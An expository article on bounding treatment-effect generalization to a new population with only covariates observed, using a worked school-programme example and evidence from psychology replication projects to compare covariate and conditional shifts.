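# Bounding unseen changes in outcomes when only the covariates of a new population are observed

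## The problem: covariates from the new population, but no outcomes

Effect generalization is the statistical problem of applying a result measured in one population to another. It is common in medicine, education and the social sciences, where trials run in a few places but inform decisions in many others. Researchers often know the covariates of people in the new population, such as age, income and schooling, but not their outcomes. They can adjust for differences in these covariates, but people with the same covariates may still respond differently in the two populations. An interval for the new result must be widened to allow for this. One way to decide how much to widen it is to assume that the unseen change is no larger than the observed change, once both are on a common scale. Another is to limit how far the new population may differ from the old one and use the worst case within that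 limit.

Suppose a school programme raises test scores in a trial at a California high school. The researchers recorded each student's age, family income and earlier grades, assigned the programme by lottery, and collected scores at the end. A school in New York is considering the same programme and wants to know what average gain to expect. It has the same background information on its own students, but none of them has taken the programme.

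### Notation and the score φ

The California students come from the source population P, and the New York students from the target population Q. X denotes the covariates, T the treatment (1 for a student in the programme, 0 otherwise) and Y the outcome. Researchers observe X, T and Y in P, but only X in Q. The experimenters choose the probability of treatment, π.

The quantity of interest, θ, is the average of a score φ that depends on one person's data. If the question concerns a mean outcome, φ = Y. If it concerns a treatment effect,

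φ = TY/π − (1−T)Y/(1−π).

With π = 1/2, a treated student who scores 70 has φ = 140, and an untreated student who scores 64 has φ = −128. Neither value is the student's gain, which nobody can observe because each student either takes the programme or does not. But the average of φ over all students is the average gain. Only a fraction π of students contribute a treated score, and dividing by π corrects for this, so TY/π averages to the mean score with everyone in the programme. The term subtracted from it averages to the mean score with nobody in the programme. For these two students, φ averages to 6, which is 70 minus 64. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) uses this score for most of the experiments it analyses, and uses φ = Y where the original test concerned a single mean.

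The source result is then θ_P = E_P[φ], and the target result is θ_Q = E_Q[φ], which is the result we would get from a very large New York trial with the same π.

### Splitting the gap between the two results

Let φ_P(x) be the average of φ among source people with covariates x. For a treatment effect, this is the average gain among California students with that profile. Let φ_Q(x) be the same thing in the target. The useful intermediate quantity is E_Q[φ_P(X)], the result for New York's mix of students if each type of student responded as in California. Adding and subtracting it gives

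θ_Q − θ_P = {E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]} + {E_Q[φ_Q(X)] − E_Q[φ_P(X)]}.

The algebra uses only the fact that averaging φ_P(X) over the source gives θ_P, and likewise for the target. The left-hand bracket is the covariate part, since the mix of people changes while the responses stay fixed. The right-hand bracket is the conditional part, where the responses change but the mix remains New York's.

Here is a version with invented numbers and a single covariate, earlier grades:

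| Students | Share in California | Share in New York | Average gain in California | Average gain in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grades | 40% | 70% | 10 | 6 |
| Higher grades | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 |

California's average gain is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points. With New York's mix of grades and California's gains, the average would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the covariate part is +2.4. New York's actual average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, so the conditional part is −2.8. The total gap is only −0.4. Because the two parts have opposite signs, adjusting for grades moves the estimate from 5.2 to 7.6, further from the true 4.8.

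Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, trace this kind of arithmetic to decompositions that social scientists have used for more than sixty years to study gaps between groups. The split depends on the order of the steps. Their version compares an original study with its replication and uses the replication's responses to measure the effect of changing the mix. With California as the original and New York as the replication, that order gives +1.2 for the covariate part and −1.6 for the conditional part, with the same total. They could choose that order because they had outcomes from both studies. Without outcomes from New York, we can compute one of the parts only in the order used above, because φ_P comes from the California trial and the mix comes from New York's records.

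### Why the available data cannot settle the conditional part

Suppose the programme adds 20 points for a student with no tutor outside school and nothing for a student who already has one, and that nobody in either state recorded tutoring. Half of California's lower-grade students lack a tutor, which produces their average gain of 10. One in ten of the higher-grade students lacks one, which produces the gain of 2. Now take two possible New Yorks with identical grades and different amounts of tutoring:

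| Population | No tutor, lower grades | No tutor, higher grades | Average gain with New York's mix of grades | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's responses | 50% | 10% | 7.6 | 0 |
| New York A | 30% | 10% | 4.8 | −2.8 |
| New York B | 60% | 20% | 9.6 | +2.0 |

New York A is the one in the earlier table. In New York B the programme does twice as well. The researchers would have the same files in both cases, a full set of California records and a list of New York students, 70% of them with lower grades. Any method that works from those files therefore produces the same spread of answers in both cases. An interval with at least a 95% chance of containing the truth in either New York can miss 4.8 at most 5% of the time and 9.6 at most 5% of the time, so it must contain both at least 90% of the time, however many Californians are enrolled.

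The problem is not specific to A and B. If scores run from 0 to 100 and nothing restricts how New York students respond, their average gain could lie anywhere from −100 to 100. Any narrower interval requires an assumption about the conditional part. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, place the problem in the tradition of partial identification that Charles Manski began, in which the data and the assumptions together yield a set of possible answers, and stronger assumptions yield a smaller set.

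Asiaee and colleagues call a variable like tutoring an unmeasured effect modifier. In the simplest case, the expected outcome is linear in the modifier. The shift at a given covariate profile is then the change in expected outcome per unit of the modifier, multiplied by the difference in the modifier's average between the two populations. For lower-grade students in New York A, that is 20 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −4 points. If either factor is zero, the modifier causes no shift. They name two other possible causes that have the same observable effect. The treatment itself may differ, as when New York teachers deliver the programme less faithfully than the trial staff did, or one person's outcome may depend on how many others receive the treatment.

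Randomization in California balances tutoring, on average, between treated and untreated students within the trial. It does not prevent these problems, because they come from a difference between states.

The usual solution is to assume covariate shift, meaning that among people with the same X, φ has the same distribution in the target as in the source. In an experiment, this holds if the treatment probability and, for each covariate profile, the distribution of outcomes with and without treatment both stay the same. The conditional part is then zero, and the answer for New York is 7.6. The assumption is slightly stronger than necessary for the average, because shifts in different groups could cancel, but there is no reason to count on that.

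Recording more covariates can help. If both schools had recorded tutoring, the difference in tutoring would move from the conditional part to the covariate part, where analysts can correct for it. But some variables will always go unrecorded, and Asiaee and colleagues note that the assumption can fail even with rich covariates and cannot be tested with the observed data. When researchers later obtained the target outcomes, as Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler did in large replication projects, they found that the assumption often failed.

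### Reweighting and the estimate θ̂_w

The intermediate quantity E_Q[φ_P(X)], which is 7.6 in the example, still matters when the assumption is false, because the intervals start from the reweighted estimate of it, θ̂_w.

The most direct method uses the density ratio w(x), which is the frequency of a covariate profile in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for lower-grade students and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for higher-grade students. Weighting each California student by w(x) gives 0.4 × 1.75 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 7.6, as it should. With a dozen covariates, the ratio can't be read from a small table, so analysts typically pool the two samples, fit a logistic regression that predicts which population a person belongs to, and convert the predicted odds into weights. They can also skip the weights, fit a regression for φ_P(x) in the source, and average its predictions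 over the target's covariates.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two. With hats for fitted quantities, n_P and n_Q for the sample sizes, and X′ for the target's covariates,

θ̂_w = (1/n_Q) Σ φ̂_P(X′_j) + (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i)·{φ_i − φ̂_P(X_i)}.

The left-hand sum is the regression answer. The right-hand sum corrects it by reweighting the regression's errors in the source, where φ is known, to the target's mix. The total is right if either the regression or the weights are right. Suppose the regression wrongly predicts a gain of 8 for lower-grade students and correctly predicts 2 for the rest. The regression answer is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. The correction is 0.4 × 1.75 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, and the total is 7.6 again. If the regression is right, its errors average to zero within each group, so the correction averages zero even with wrong weights.

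Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, report that doubly robust estimates are usually more precise than those from weighting alone and nearly as precise as those from regression alone. But when the regression model is wrong and the weights are highly variable, doubly robust estimates can do worse than the same regression alone.

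Entropy balancing avoids modelling the density ratio. The analyst picks some features of the covariates, such as mean age and mean income, and looks for non-negative weights that sum to one and make the weighted source averages equal the target averages. Many sets of weights usually qualify, so the method uses the set with the smallest Σ w_i log w_i, which keeps the weights as even as the matching allows. In an experiment, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler impose the matching in the treated and untreated groups separately.

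Matching a few averages is enough when the expected outcome is a linear combination of the matched features. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) gives the identity for a mean outcome: under this condition, if the feature averages are equal, the reweighted average of the expected outcome exactly equals its average over the target's covariates. If outcomes rise with age and then fall, matching only mean age leaves an error, and the analyst should also match the mean of age squared.

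All these methods target 7.6, whether the real New York is A or B. Double robustness protects against a bad regression or a bad model of the weights, but it doesn't account for tutoring.

### Overlap

All of this requires every kind of person in the target to appear in the source as well. If New York has students who are still learning English and the California school has none, then φ_P(x) is undefined for them, and weighting cannot fix that. A regression will still give a prediction for these students, but only by extrapolating the fitted curve. For the same reason, X cannot include state, since every source student is in California and every target student is in New York. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler give the example of country for studies in different countries.

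Near-failures of overlap also cause trouble. Suppose such students make up 1% of a California sample of 500 and 20% of New York's students. Each of the five in the sample needs a weight of 20, so five students determine a fifth of the estimate. Formal versions of the condition therefore require more than the presence of such students in the sample. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) requires the probability of taking part in the trial, given the covariates, to stay above some positive number. Unlike the covariate shift assumption, overlap concerns only X, so researchers can look for failures before they estimate anything.

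### What an interval is supposed to contain

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains its target value. The target could be any of three quantities, which require intervals of very different widths.

An interval for the new population could be meant to cover the target parameter θ_Q, the average gain over the whole New York population, which is probably what a policymaker wants. It could instead be meant to cover θ̂_Q, the estimate that a New York study of ordinary size would report, which equals θ_Q plus sampling error. In a trial with 200 treated and 200 untreated students whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 points. Even someone who knew that θ_Q was exactly 4.8 would therefore need an interval of 4.8 ± 2.9 to contain the reported estimate 95% of the time. A third possibility is to cover one student's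 outcome. With the same standard deviation and roughly bell-shaped scores, that interval would have to extend about 29 points on either side of the mean, and more data would not narrow it.

Evaluations use the reported estimate because nobody observes θ_Q. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler work with projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiment. They take one site as the source and another as the target, hide the target's outcomes, build an interval from the remaining data, and check whether it contains the target's own estimate. Each ordered pair of sites gives one check, so ten sites give ninety. These checks are not independent, since each site appears in eighteen of them. Even if 95% of the intervals contain the target's estimate, that does not guarantee coverage for any particular pair.

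They prefer coverage to average error because errors in opposite directions cancel. The reweighted estimate is 2.8 points too high for New York A and 2.0 points too low for New York B, so its average error is only 0.4 points even though it is badly wrong in both places.

How often an interval contains the estimate also depends on the size of the studies. In New York A, with trials of 400 students in each state, an interval that allows for sampling error but ignores the conditional part would contain New York's estimate about 74% of the time, if we leave aside the extra noise that weighting adds. With 4,000 students in each state, the interval would be narrower but still centered on the wrong number, and it would contain the estimate about 1% of the time.

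## How far adjusting for covariates falls short

The example of the two New Yorks is invented. Measuring the conditional part in practice requires outcomes from both populations, with the same experiment and the same covariates in each. Large replication projects in psychology come close to this. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler used two of them, which together contain 680 studies from 65 sites, where a study is one hypothesis tested at one site.

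### Two replication projects

The Pipeline project supplies 140 of the studies. Its 25 laboratories tested ten hypotheses about moral judgement, all from the unpublished work of a single laboratory. Some laboratories recruited more than one population, so there were 29 sites, each testing about five hypotheses on average. As Jin and Rothenhäusler note, the project's leader invited laboratories where theory predicted that the original finding would replicate with the original materials. Large systematic differences between such sites are unlikely, though small differences in how each laboratory ran the study are inevitable.

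Many Labs 1 supplies the other 540 studies, from 36 sites that volunteered. In *Data from Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues describe 13 effects and more than 6,000 participants, some in laboratories and some online. That is roughly 170 people per site. If they are split evenly between two experimental groups, the standard error is about 0.15 standard deviations of the outcome for one site's effect and about 0.22 for the difference between two sites' effects. Conditional shifts much smaller than this second standard error would hardly affect coverage in this test.

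The covariates are background characteristics of the participants, mostly demographics that experimenters routinely record. Klein and colleagues also describe the setting of each replication, but analysts cannot adjust for a feature that everyone at a site shares, for the same reason they cannot adjust for state in the school example.

Both projects also avoid the publication bias that affects comparisons between a published study and its replication. Journals favour striking results, so a published effect may be too large even if the two populations are identical. In a multi-site project, every site runs the same study and the analysis includes all the results.

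### The two intervals

For each hypothesis, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler ran the site-pair test described earlier. A hypothesis tested at all 36 Many Labs sites gives 1,260 ordered pairs. Each site appears in 70 of them, so one unusual site can produce a good share of the misses.

The simplest 95% interval rests on the assumption that the two populations are the same:

θ̂_P ± 1.96·σ̂·√(1/n_P + 1/n_Q),

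where θ̂_P is the source estimate and σ̂ is the standard deviation of φ in the source. The term 1/n_Q is there because the target's own estimate has sampling error. In the school example, σ is about 30 points if we first subtract the overall mean from every score, which leaves the average gain unchanged. With 400 students in each state, the interval is 5.2 ± 4.2.

An interval that allows for covariate shift only has the reweighted estimate θ̂_w at its centre. Its width follows from comparing the doubly robust estimate with the estimate that New York would report. Let ε = φ − φ_P(X) be the part of φ that the covariates do not predict. Both estimates contain the average of φ_P over the same New York students, so that average drops out of the difference. What remains is the sampling error in New York's residuals and in California's weighted residuals. This gives

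θ̂_w ± 1.96·√(A/n_P + B/n_Q),

where A is the source average of ŵ²ε̂² and B is the source average of ŵε̂². If the residuals have the same standard deviation s for every kind of student, the formula simplifies to

θ̂_w ± 1.96·s·√(E_P[w²]/n_P + 1/n_Q).

In the school example, E_P[w²] is 0.4 × 1.75² + 0.6 × 0.5² = 1.375. After weighting, the 400 Californians carry as much information as about 291 unweighted students. Grades predict little of φ, so s is still about 30, and the interval is 7.6 ± 4.5. Entropy balancing gives the same kind of interval with different weights.

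### Coverage in the replication data

If the populations were the same, the no-shift intervals would contain about 95% of the target estimates. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler found that the intervals often contained fewer. So the sites differ, even in the Pipeline project, where the way sites were invited made similar results more likely.

Even after adjusting for covariates, the intervals around the doubly robust and entropy-balanced estimates still fell short of 95% coverage. According to *distribution shift*, Rothenhäusler's web page on the research, reweighting the Pipeline data with either method also did not move the source point estimates closer to the target's.

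Jin and Rothenhäusler repeated the exercise on the Pipeline data in 2026, and the covariate-shift methods again had large errors and low coverage. They suggest two possible causes, a failure of the covariate shift assumption and unstable weights. One of their methods, stable balancing weights, matches the covariate averages using the least variable weights possible. It could still have low coverage, which makes unstable weights less convincing as the whole explanation. But they used the same dataset, and both worked on the original analysis, so the repetition is only weak evidence that the result holds elsewhere.

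### How adjustment can lower coverage

A partial correction is not always better than none, as the school example shows. The table gives the approximate chance that each 95% interval contains the estimate from a New York trial, with 400 students in each state. The adjusted figure for New York A is slightly above the 74% given earlier because it includes the noise from weighting.

| Population | True average gain | No-shift interval | Covariate-shift interval |
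|---|---|---|---|
| New York A | 4.8 | 95% | 77% |
| New York B | 9.6 | 45% | 86% |

In New York A, the case discussed earlier, the two parts have opposite signs, and adjustment moves the estimate away from the truth. In New York B, both parts are positive, so removing one helps a great deal, but coverage is still too low.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler give a simulated example of how the parts can have opposite signs. A programme encourages students to do background reading, which helps far more if they have taken calculus. At the original university, students are about 19 and calculus is compulsory. At the replication university, they are about 21 on average, calculus is optional, and older students are more likely to have taken it. Nobody recorded who had taken calculus. The replication's staff also deliver the programme less well. The simulation's formulas give a true effect of 3.0 in the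 original and about 0.9 in the replication. Reweighting the replication to match the original's ages gives more weight to young students, few of whom have taken calculus there. This makes the two groups less alike in how many have taken calculus, and the effect falls to about 0.4.

Adjustment can also make the interval too narrow, because it replaces σ, the full standard deviation of φ used in the no-shift interval, with the residual standard deviation s. Suppose the covariates predict half the variance of φ but have the same distribution in both places, so the weights are all close to 1. The adjusted interval is about 29% narrower. If a conditional shift moves the target result by one standard error of the unadjusted comparison, coverage is about 83% without adjustment and 71% with it. This matters most for hypotheses about a single mean, because much of the variation in a treatment-effect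 score comes from random assignment and from individual differences that demographics predict poorly.

Uneven weights can make the interval much too short, even though the formula includes w² to allow for the extra noise. The analyst has to estimate that noise from the residuals. If five people carry a fifth of the total weight, the estimate depends largely on their five residuals, and it will be too small if their outcomes happen to lie close to the fitted curve.

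### Earlier studies of how much covariates explain

The psychology projects have small samples and fairly limited covariates, so their results might reflect poor measurement. Evidence from welfare-to-work programmes makes this explanation less likely. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed three multi-site experiments from 1988 to 1994, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites in seven American states. Each site randomly assigned people either to attend a job training programme or to be barred from it. The main outcomes were employment and earnings two years later, and the 23 covariates included earlier earnings, number of dependent children and high school completion.

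These sites differed a lot in whom they enrolled. In one of the three experiments, every site had a larger share of new welfare applicants than any site in the other two. Lu and colleagues reweighted all 59 sites towards one common covariate distribution, balancing the covariates only approximately because exact balance is often impossible with so many. The adjusted effects would have been much closer together if the mix of participants had caused most of the differences in effect. By one of the paper's measures, the covariates explained only about 10% of the variation between sites. If we read that as a share of variance, adjustment reduces the standard deviation of the effects by only about 5%. The remaining variation could come from features of the sites, such as the local job market, or from unrecorded differences between participants, and reweighting cannot separate the two.

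Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler asked a similar question about three published experiments and their replications.

Adjusting for covariates failed most clearly in a study of eye movements and false memory. In the original Dutch study, with 82 students, moving the eyes from side to side while recalling a video of a car crash reduced the number of correct answers by 1.14 on average. In a Californian replication with 120 students, the reduction was 0.09. The replicators suspected that depression explained the difference, since over 13% of their students had moderate or severe scores and none of the Dutch students did. Matching the samples on depression, age, sex and baseline reactions to the video made little or no difference. National culture is not an obvious explanation either, because another replication in the Netherlands also found little or no effect.

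In an economics experiment, 69 American students watched either a comedy clip or a nature clip and then valued payments they would receive later. The comedy clip raised those valuations by about $3, but in a British replication with 168 students it lowered them by about 6 cents. Matching on religion and race did not reduce the gap. The evidence for a conditional shift is weaker here, because selection and sampling error could explain the whole difference if the original study could have been published and replicated only with a p-value below 0.05.

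The remaining pair of studies, an original with 856 participants and a replication with 1,583, asked people to judge the accuracy of one headline and measured whether this made them more selective in sharing news about COVID-19. The main outcome was the difference between the effects on true and false headlines, and covariates explained almost none of the gap between the studies on this measure. But adjusting for covariates cut the estimated gap roughly in half for true headlines alone and for false headlines alone. These two corrections cancelled in the main outcome. Neither was statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive, but covariates that explain little of the gap in a summary measure can still explain more of the gaps in its components.

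In a 2023 preprint, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky used a similar decomposition to study why a prediction model's accuracy declines in a new population. Jin and Rothenhäusler cite it among the studies in which substantial differences often remained after adjustment for covariates. Because a model's accuracy is a different quantity from a treatment effect, the preprint supports the general point but doesn't show how large the conditional part would be in an experiment.

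### Small average error, poor coverage

The most favourable earlier result comes from Kern, Stuart, Hill and Green (2016), who used results from individual sites of a multi-site experiment to predict the effects at other sites. Flexible models of the outcome came closest to the measured effects, and linear regression was nearly as close. In their simulations, however, all the methods did poorly when unmeasured differences violated the assumptions behind the adjustment.

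Predictions can be good on average even when coverage is low, as it is in the replication projects, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The errors for the two New Yorks largely cancel in this way.

Coverage falls as the conditional parts grow relative to the sampling error. If they are roughly bell-shaped across targets and their standard deviation equals the standard error used for the interval, the true variance of the prediction error is twice the variance the interval is based on. A nominal 95% interval then covers about 83% of the time. With ten times as many participants at every site, the sampling variance falls to a tenth while the conditional parts stay the same, and coverage drops to about 45%. The average bias is zero in both cases. Jin and Rothenhäusler found this problem in income data from American states, where the samples are large and intervals based only on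 sampling error had low coverage.

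## Putting the two shifts on a common scale

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler argue that the unseen (conditional) shift can be smaller than the visible one even when adjusting for covariates leaves most of a gap in place. The comparison depends on how we measure a shift. In the replication data, the conditional shift was usually the smaller of the two once they had divided each by a suitable standard deviation. If it were the larger, the visible shift would be a poor guide to how wide an interval should be.

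### Raw and standardized measures

The simplest measures are the covariate and conditional parts of the gap, in the units of the outcome. For New York A, these are +2.4 and −2.8 points. A school would care about these numbers, but they combine how much the population changed with how strongly the result responds to that change. If the programme helped every student equally, the covariate part would be zero even if the two states' students were very different.

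Dividing each part by its own standard deviation in the source removes the second factor:

relative covariate shift = |E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ_P(X))

t_Y|X = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / s, where s = sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)).

In California the average gain is 10 points for 40% of students and 2 points for the rest, so φ_P(X) has a standard deviation of 8 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 3.9. The relative covariate shift is 2.4/3.9 = 0.61. The residual standard deviation s is about 30, so t_Y|X is −2.8/30 = −0.09. The conditional shift is slightly larger in magnitude than the covariate shift when both are measured in points, but less than a sixth as large when each is divided by its standard deviation.

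Both standardized measures are scale invariant. Marking the tests out of 10 instead of 100 would divide the raw parts by ten but leave 0.61 and −0.09 unchanged, so researchers can compare hypotheses whose outcomes have different units. The order of the two shifts reverses because 3.9 and 30 are so far apart. Units do not explain the reversal, since rescaling the scores would not change the ratio of the raw parts.

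Despite scale invariance, the choice of zero point can affect the comparison. The figure of 30 for s assumes that the analyst subtracts the overall mean from every score before computing φ. If scores average about 67 and are left uncentred, φ is about +134 for a typical treated student and −134 for a typical untreated one, and s rises to about 137. The average gain is the same, but t_Y|X shrinks from −0.09 to −0.02. For a treatment effect, analysts therefore need to centre the scores before comparing the two shifts. For a single mean, where φ = Y, adding a constant makes no difference.

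### Reconciling the two findings

Let R² be the share of the variance of φ that the covariates predict in the source. The definitions give

|conditional part| / |covariate part| = (|t_Y|X| / relative covariate shift) × √((1 − R²)/R²).

In the school example, R² is about 1.7% and the square root is about 7.7. If the two standardized shifts were equal, the conditional part would be about 7.7 times as large as the covariate part in points. When covariates predict little of the outcome, adjusting for them can't move the estimate far, even if the covariates have changed a great deal.

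In the welfare-to-work result, covariates explained less than 10% of the variation between sites, which fits this pattern. Suppose the covariates predicted 1% of the variance of φ, and the covariate and conditional parts varied independently across sites. For the covariate part to account for even 5% of the variation, the standardized covariate shifts would have to be about 2.3 times as large as the conditional ones. So the earlier studies were right that adjustment removes little of the gap, but this does not show that the populations changed more in unseen respects than in visible ones.

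For treatment effects, though, dividing by s makes a small t_Y|X fairly easy to get. Most of the 30 points in s comes from random assignment and ordinary differences between students, neither of which has to change between states. In the tutoring example, suppose nobody in New York had a tutor. The programme would then add 20 points for everyone, and the conditional part would be 20 − 7.6 = 12.4 points. That would be a very large error in practice, but t_Y|X would be only 0.41, below the covariate shift of 0.61. No change in tutoring could make the conditional shift larger than the covariate shift here. If the share of lower-grade students in New York were 45% instead of 70%, the covariate shift would be only 0.10, and a large change in tutoring could easily exceed it.

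### When the covariates predict little

A practical problem with the relative covariate shift is that sd_P(φ_P(X)) can be close to zero. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler note that this is a risk in social science, where covariates may explain little of the outcome.

Suppose the gain hardly varied with grades, so that the standard deviation of φ_P(X) was 0.5 points. With the same change in grades, the covariate part would be about 0.3 points. With 400 Californians, the estimate of that part would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, because weighting also changes the average of the residuals. After dividing by 0.5, the true value would be 0.6 and the standard error 1.8. The analyst would also have to estimate the standard deviation of 0.5, which means finding a variance component of 0.25 in a total variance of about 900. Estimating the standard deviation as 0.1 would make the measure five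 times too large, and estimating it as zero would leave the measure undefined.

The stabilized pair keeps t_Y|X for the conditional shift and replaces the covariate measure with one that does not involve the outcome. For L uncorrelated covariates,

t_X = √[ (1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) ].

Each term is the difference in a covariate's mean, measured in source standard deviations and then squared. Suppose the schools recorded four uncorrelated covariates with standardized differences of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The squares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, their average is 0.075, and t_X = √0.075 = 0.274. If the adjusted result were still 2.8 points too high and s = 30, then t_Y|X would be −2.8/30 = −0.093, and the shift ratio r = t_Y|X / t_X would be −0.093/0.274 = −0.34.

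The drawback of this stability is that t_X is no longer specific to the result under study. Suppose the average gain is a linear function of the four covariates. If it depends only on the covariate with a difference of 0.4, the relative covariate shift is 0.4, and if it depends only on the one with a difference of 0.1, the shift is 0.1. If the gain rises equally with all four, and all four means are higher in the target, the relative shift is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1)/√4 = 0.5. If the gain instead falls at that same rate with the covariates whose differences are 0.2 and 0.3, while still rising with the other two, the effects cancel and the relative shift is zero.

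The squared relative shift, averaged with equal weight over every possible direction of the coefficients, is exactly t_X². So t_X is a typical relative shift for a result whose dependence on the covariates we do not know. The largest possible relative shift is √L times t_X, or 0.55 here. The substitution makes sense if a shift affects all directions about equally, as it does in the random perturbation model, where many small groups in the population become more or less common at random. It makes less sense if the researchers know that one covariate drives the result and has changed the most.

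### Estimating the measures

Estimating t_X requires only sample means and variances of the covariates. For t_Y|X, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler subtract the reweighted estimate θ̂_w from the target's own estimate and divide the difference by an estimate of s. They use doubly robust estimators for s and for the standard deviation of φ_P(X).

Both estimates would differ from zero even if the two populations were identical. With 170 people at each site, a standardized difference in means has a standard error of √(1/170 + 1/170) = 0.11. The estimate of t_Y|X would vary around zero by about 0.11, or slightly more because of the weighting. The estimate of t_X can't be negative, so sampling error biases it upwards, to about 0.11 on average if there are many covariates. At this sample size, a reader could learn little about the populations from a ratio of two small estimates.

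### The observed ratios

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler computed both measures for every ordered pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis. Shifts tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites, and their size also varied by hypothesis. In all these comparisons, t_X exceeded the absolute value of t_Y|X for most pairs. Covariate shifts tended to be larger where conditional shifts were larger.

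An interval built by assuming |r| ≤ 1 contains the target's estimate exactly when the estimated ratio is between −1 and 1. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler report that such intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases, so for most hypotheses at least 95% of the pairs had ratios within that range.

They also compared the quantiles of r within each hypothesis with those of a normal distribution. The observed quantiles were smooth and similar in shape to normal ones. They suggest that analysts who want a limit for a chosen confidence level multiply the standard normal quantile by about 0.75. At 95% this gives ±1.47, which is more cautious than ±1. If r were exactly normal with a standard deviation of 0.75, only 82% of ratios would lie between −1 and 1. For 95% to do so, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.51. It is therefore better to treat 0.75 as an allowance for hypotheses with unusually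 spread-out ratios than as the standard deviation for a typical hypothesis.

In their view, the smooth quantiles suggest that the shifts are random rather than adversarial. The shape alone is weak evidence for this. If all the sites had identical populations and five uncorrelated covariates, r would approximately follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also smooth and bell-shaped. The symmetry around zero is not very informative either, because every pair of sites appears in both directions. If people at one site respond more strongly than similar people at another, the conditional part is positive in one direction and usually negative in the other.

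The spread of the ratios is more informative. With identical populations and five covariates, only about 64% of ratios would lie between −1 and 1. The observed share was much higher for most hypotheses, which sampling error cannot easily explain. The covariates must have differed between sites, and by more than the conditional distributions did on this scale.

### Results with other measures

The pattern depends on the choice of measures. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler ran an ablation on the Pipeline data, repeating the analysis with one ingredient removed at a time. When they used raw contributions, the covariate shift no longer bounded the conditional shift. We would expect this when covariates predict little of φ, because the covariate part is then small however the population changes.

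Dividing each part by its own standard deviation solved the problem of scale but gave much wider intervals, because the covariate measure was numerically unstable. Suppose t_Y|X is 0.1 for a pair of sites and the covariate measure happens to come out at 0.02, so the ratio is 5. To choose a multiplier large enough for 95% of pairs, an analyst has to allow for ratios like this one, and then applies the same multiplier to pairs whose covariate measure is ten or twenty times larger.

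A measure chosen because it produces a clear pattern may fail on new data. The best check on this is a dataset that Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler added in 2025, after publishing the definition of t_X in their 2024 preprint. It comes from Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson, who tested four hypotheses on 13 online and offline panels that they chose because they expected differences among them. The covariate shift again exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, so the limit of 1 held, but r was much smaller than in the replication projects. One likely reason is that researchers who look for varied panels select on characteristics they can see, which raises t_X more than it raises t_Y|X. A multiplier from one kind of study may therefore fit another poorly.

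### Which covariates to include

t_X depends on which covariates the researchers recorded. If they had recorded only one of the four covariates in the example, t_X could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. The conditional measure can change too, because dropping a relevant covariate moves its effect from the covariate part to the conditional part. The ratio r therefore depends on the choice of covariates as well as on the two populations.

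Adding covariates unrelated to the outcome leaves t_Y|X unchanged but can raise or lower t_X. The table starts from the four covariates above, with t_Y|X fixed at −0.093, and does not account for sampling error.

| Covariates | t_X | r |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.274 | −0.34 |
| Four more, with no difference in means | 0.194 | −0.48 |
| Twelve more, with no difference in means | 0.137 | −0.68 |
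| One more, with a difference of 1.0 | 0.510 | −0.18 |

With 31 irrelevant covariates that do not differ between the populations, the ratio would pass −1, even though neither the students nor the programme had changed. In real samples, t_X would fall more slowly because each added covariate would show some difference by chance. An irrelevant covariate with a large difference has the opposite effect and makes the limit on the conditional shift too loose. Analysts can therefore tighten or loosen the limit by choosing covariates after seeing t_X, so they should settle the list beforehand.

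Deliberate matching causes a more serious failure. If every site recruits to the same quotas for age, sex and schooling, t_X for those covariates is close to zero, but unrecorded differences may be no smaller. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler accept that nobody could then judge the unseen shift from the covariates alone. A milder version of the problem arises because t_X uses only means. If New York had more very young and very old students than California but the same average age, age would add nothing to t_X unless the analyst also included age squared.

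### Correlated covariates

The simple formula for t_X counts the same change more than once when covariates are correlated. Family income and parents' education, for example, often rise together. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1 in California, their correlation is 0.8, and both averages are 0.3 higher in New York. The simple formula gives 0.3.

Standardizing by the covariance matrix corrects for the overlap. We replace the two covariates with uncorrelated combinations, each scaled to have variance 1 in the source, and apply the formula to those. Here the combinations are income plus education and income minus education. The sum has a variance of 3.6 and its average rises by 0.6, so its standardized difference is 0.6/√3.6 = 0.32. The average of the other combination does not change. The corrected t_X is √((0.32² + 0)/2) = 0.22.

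If income were 0.3 higher in New York and education 0.3 lower, the simple formula would again give 0.3. But families with higher incomes and less education are unusual in California, so this is a much bigger change in the population. Income minus education has a variance of only 0.4, so its standardized difference is 0.6/√0.4 = 0.95, and the corrected t_X is 0.67.

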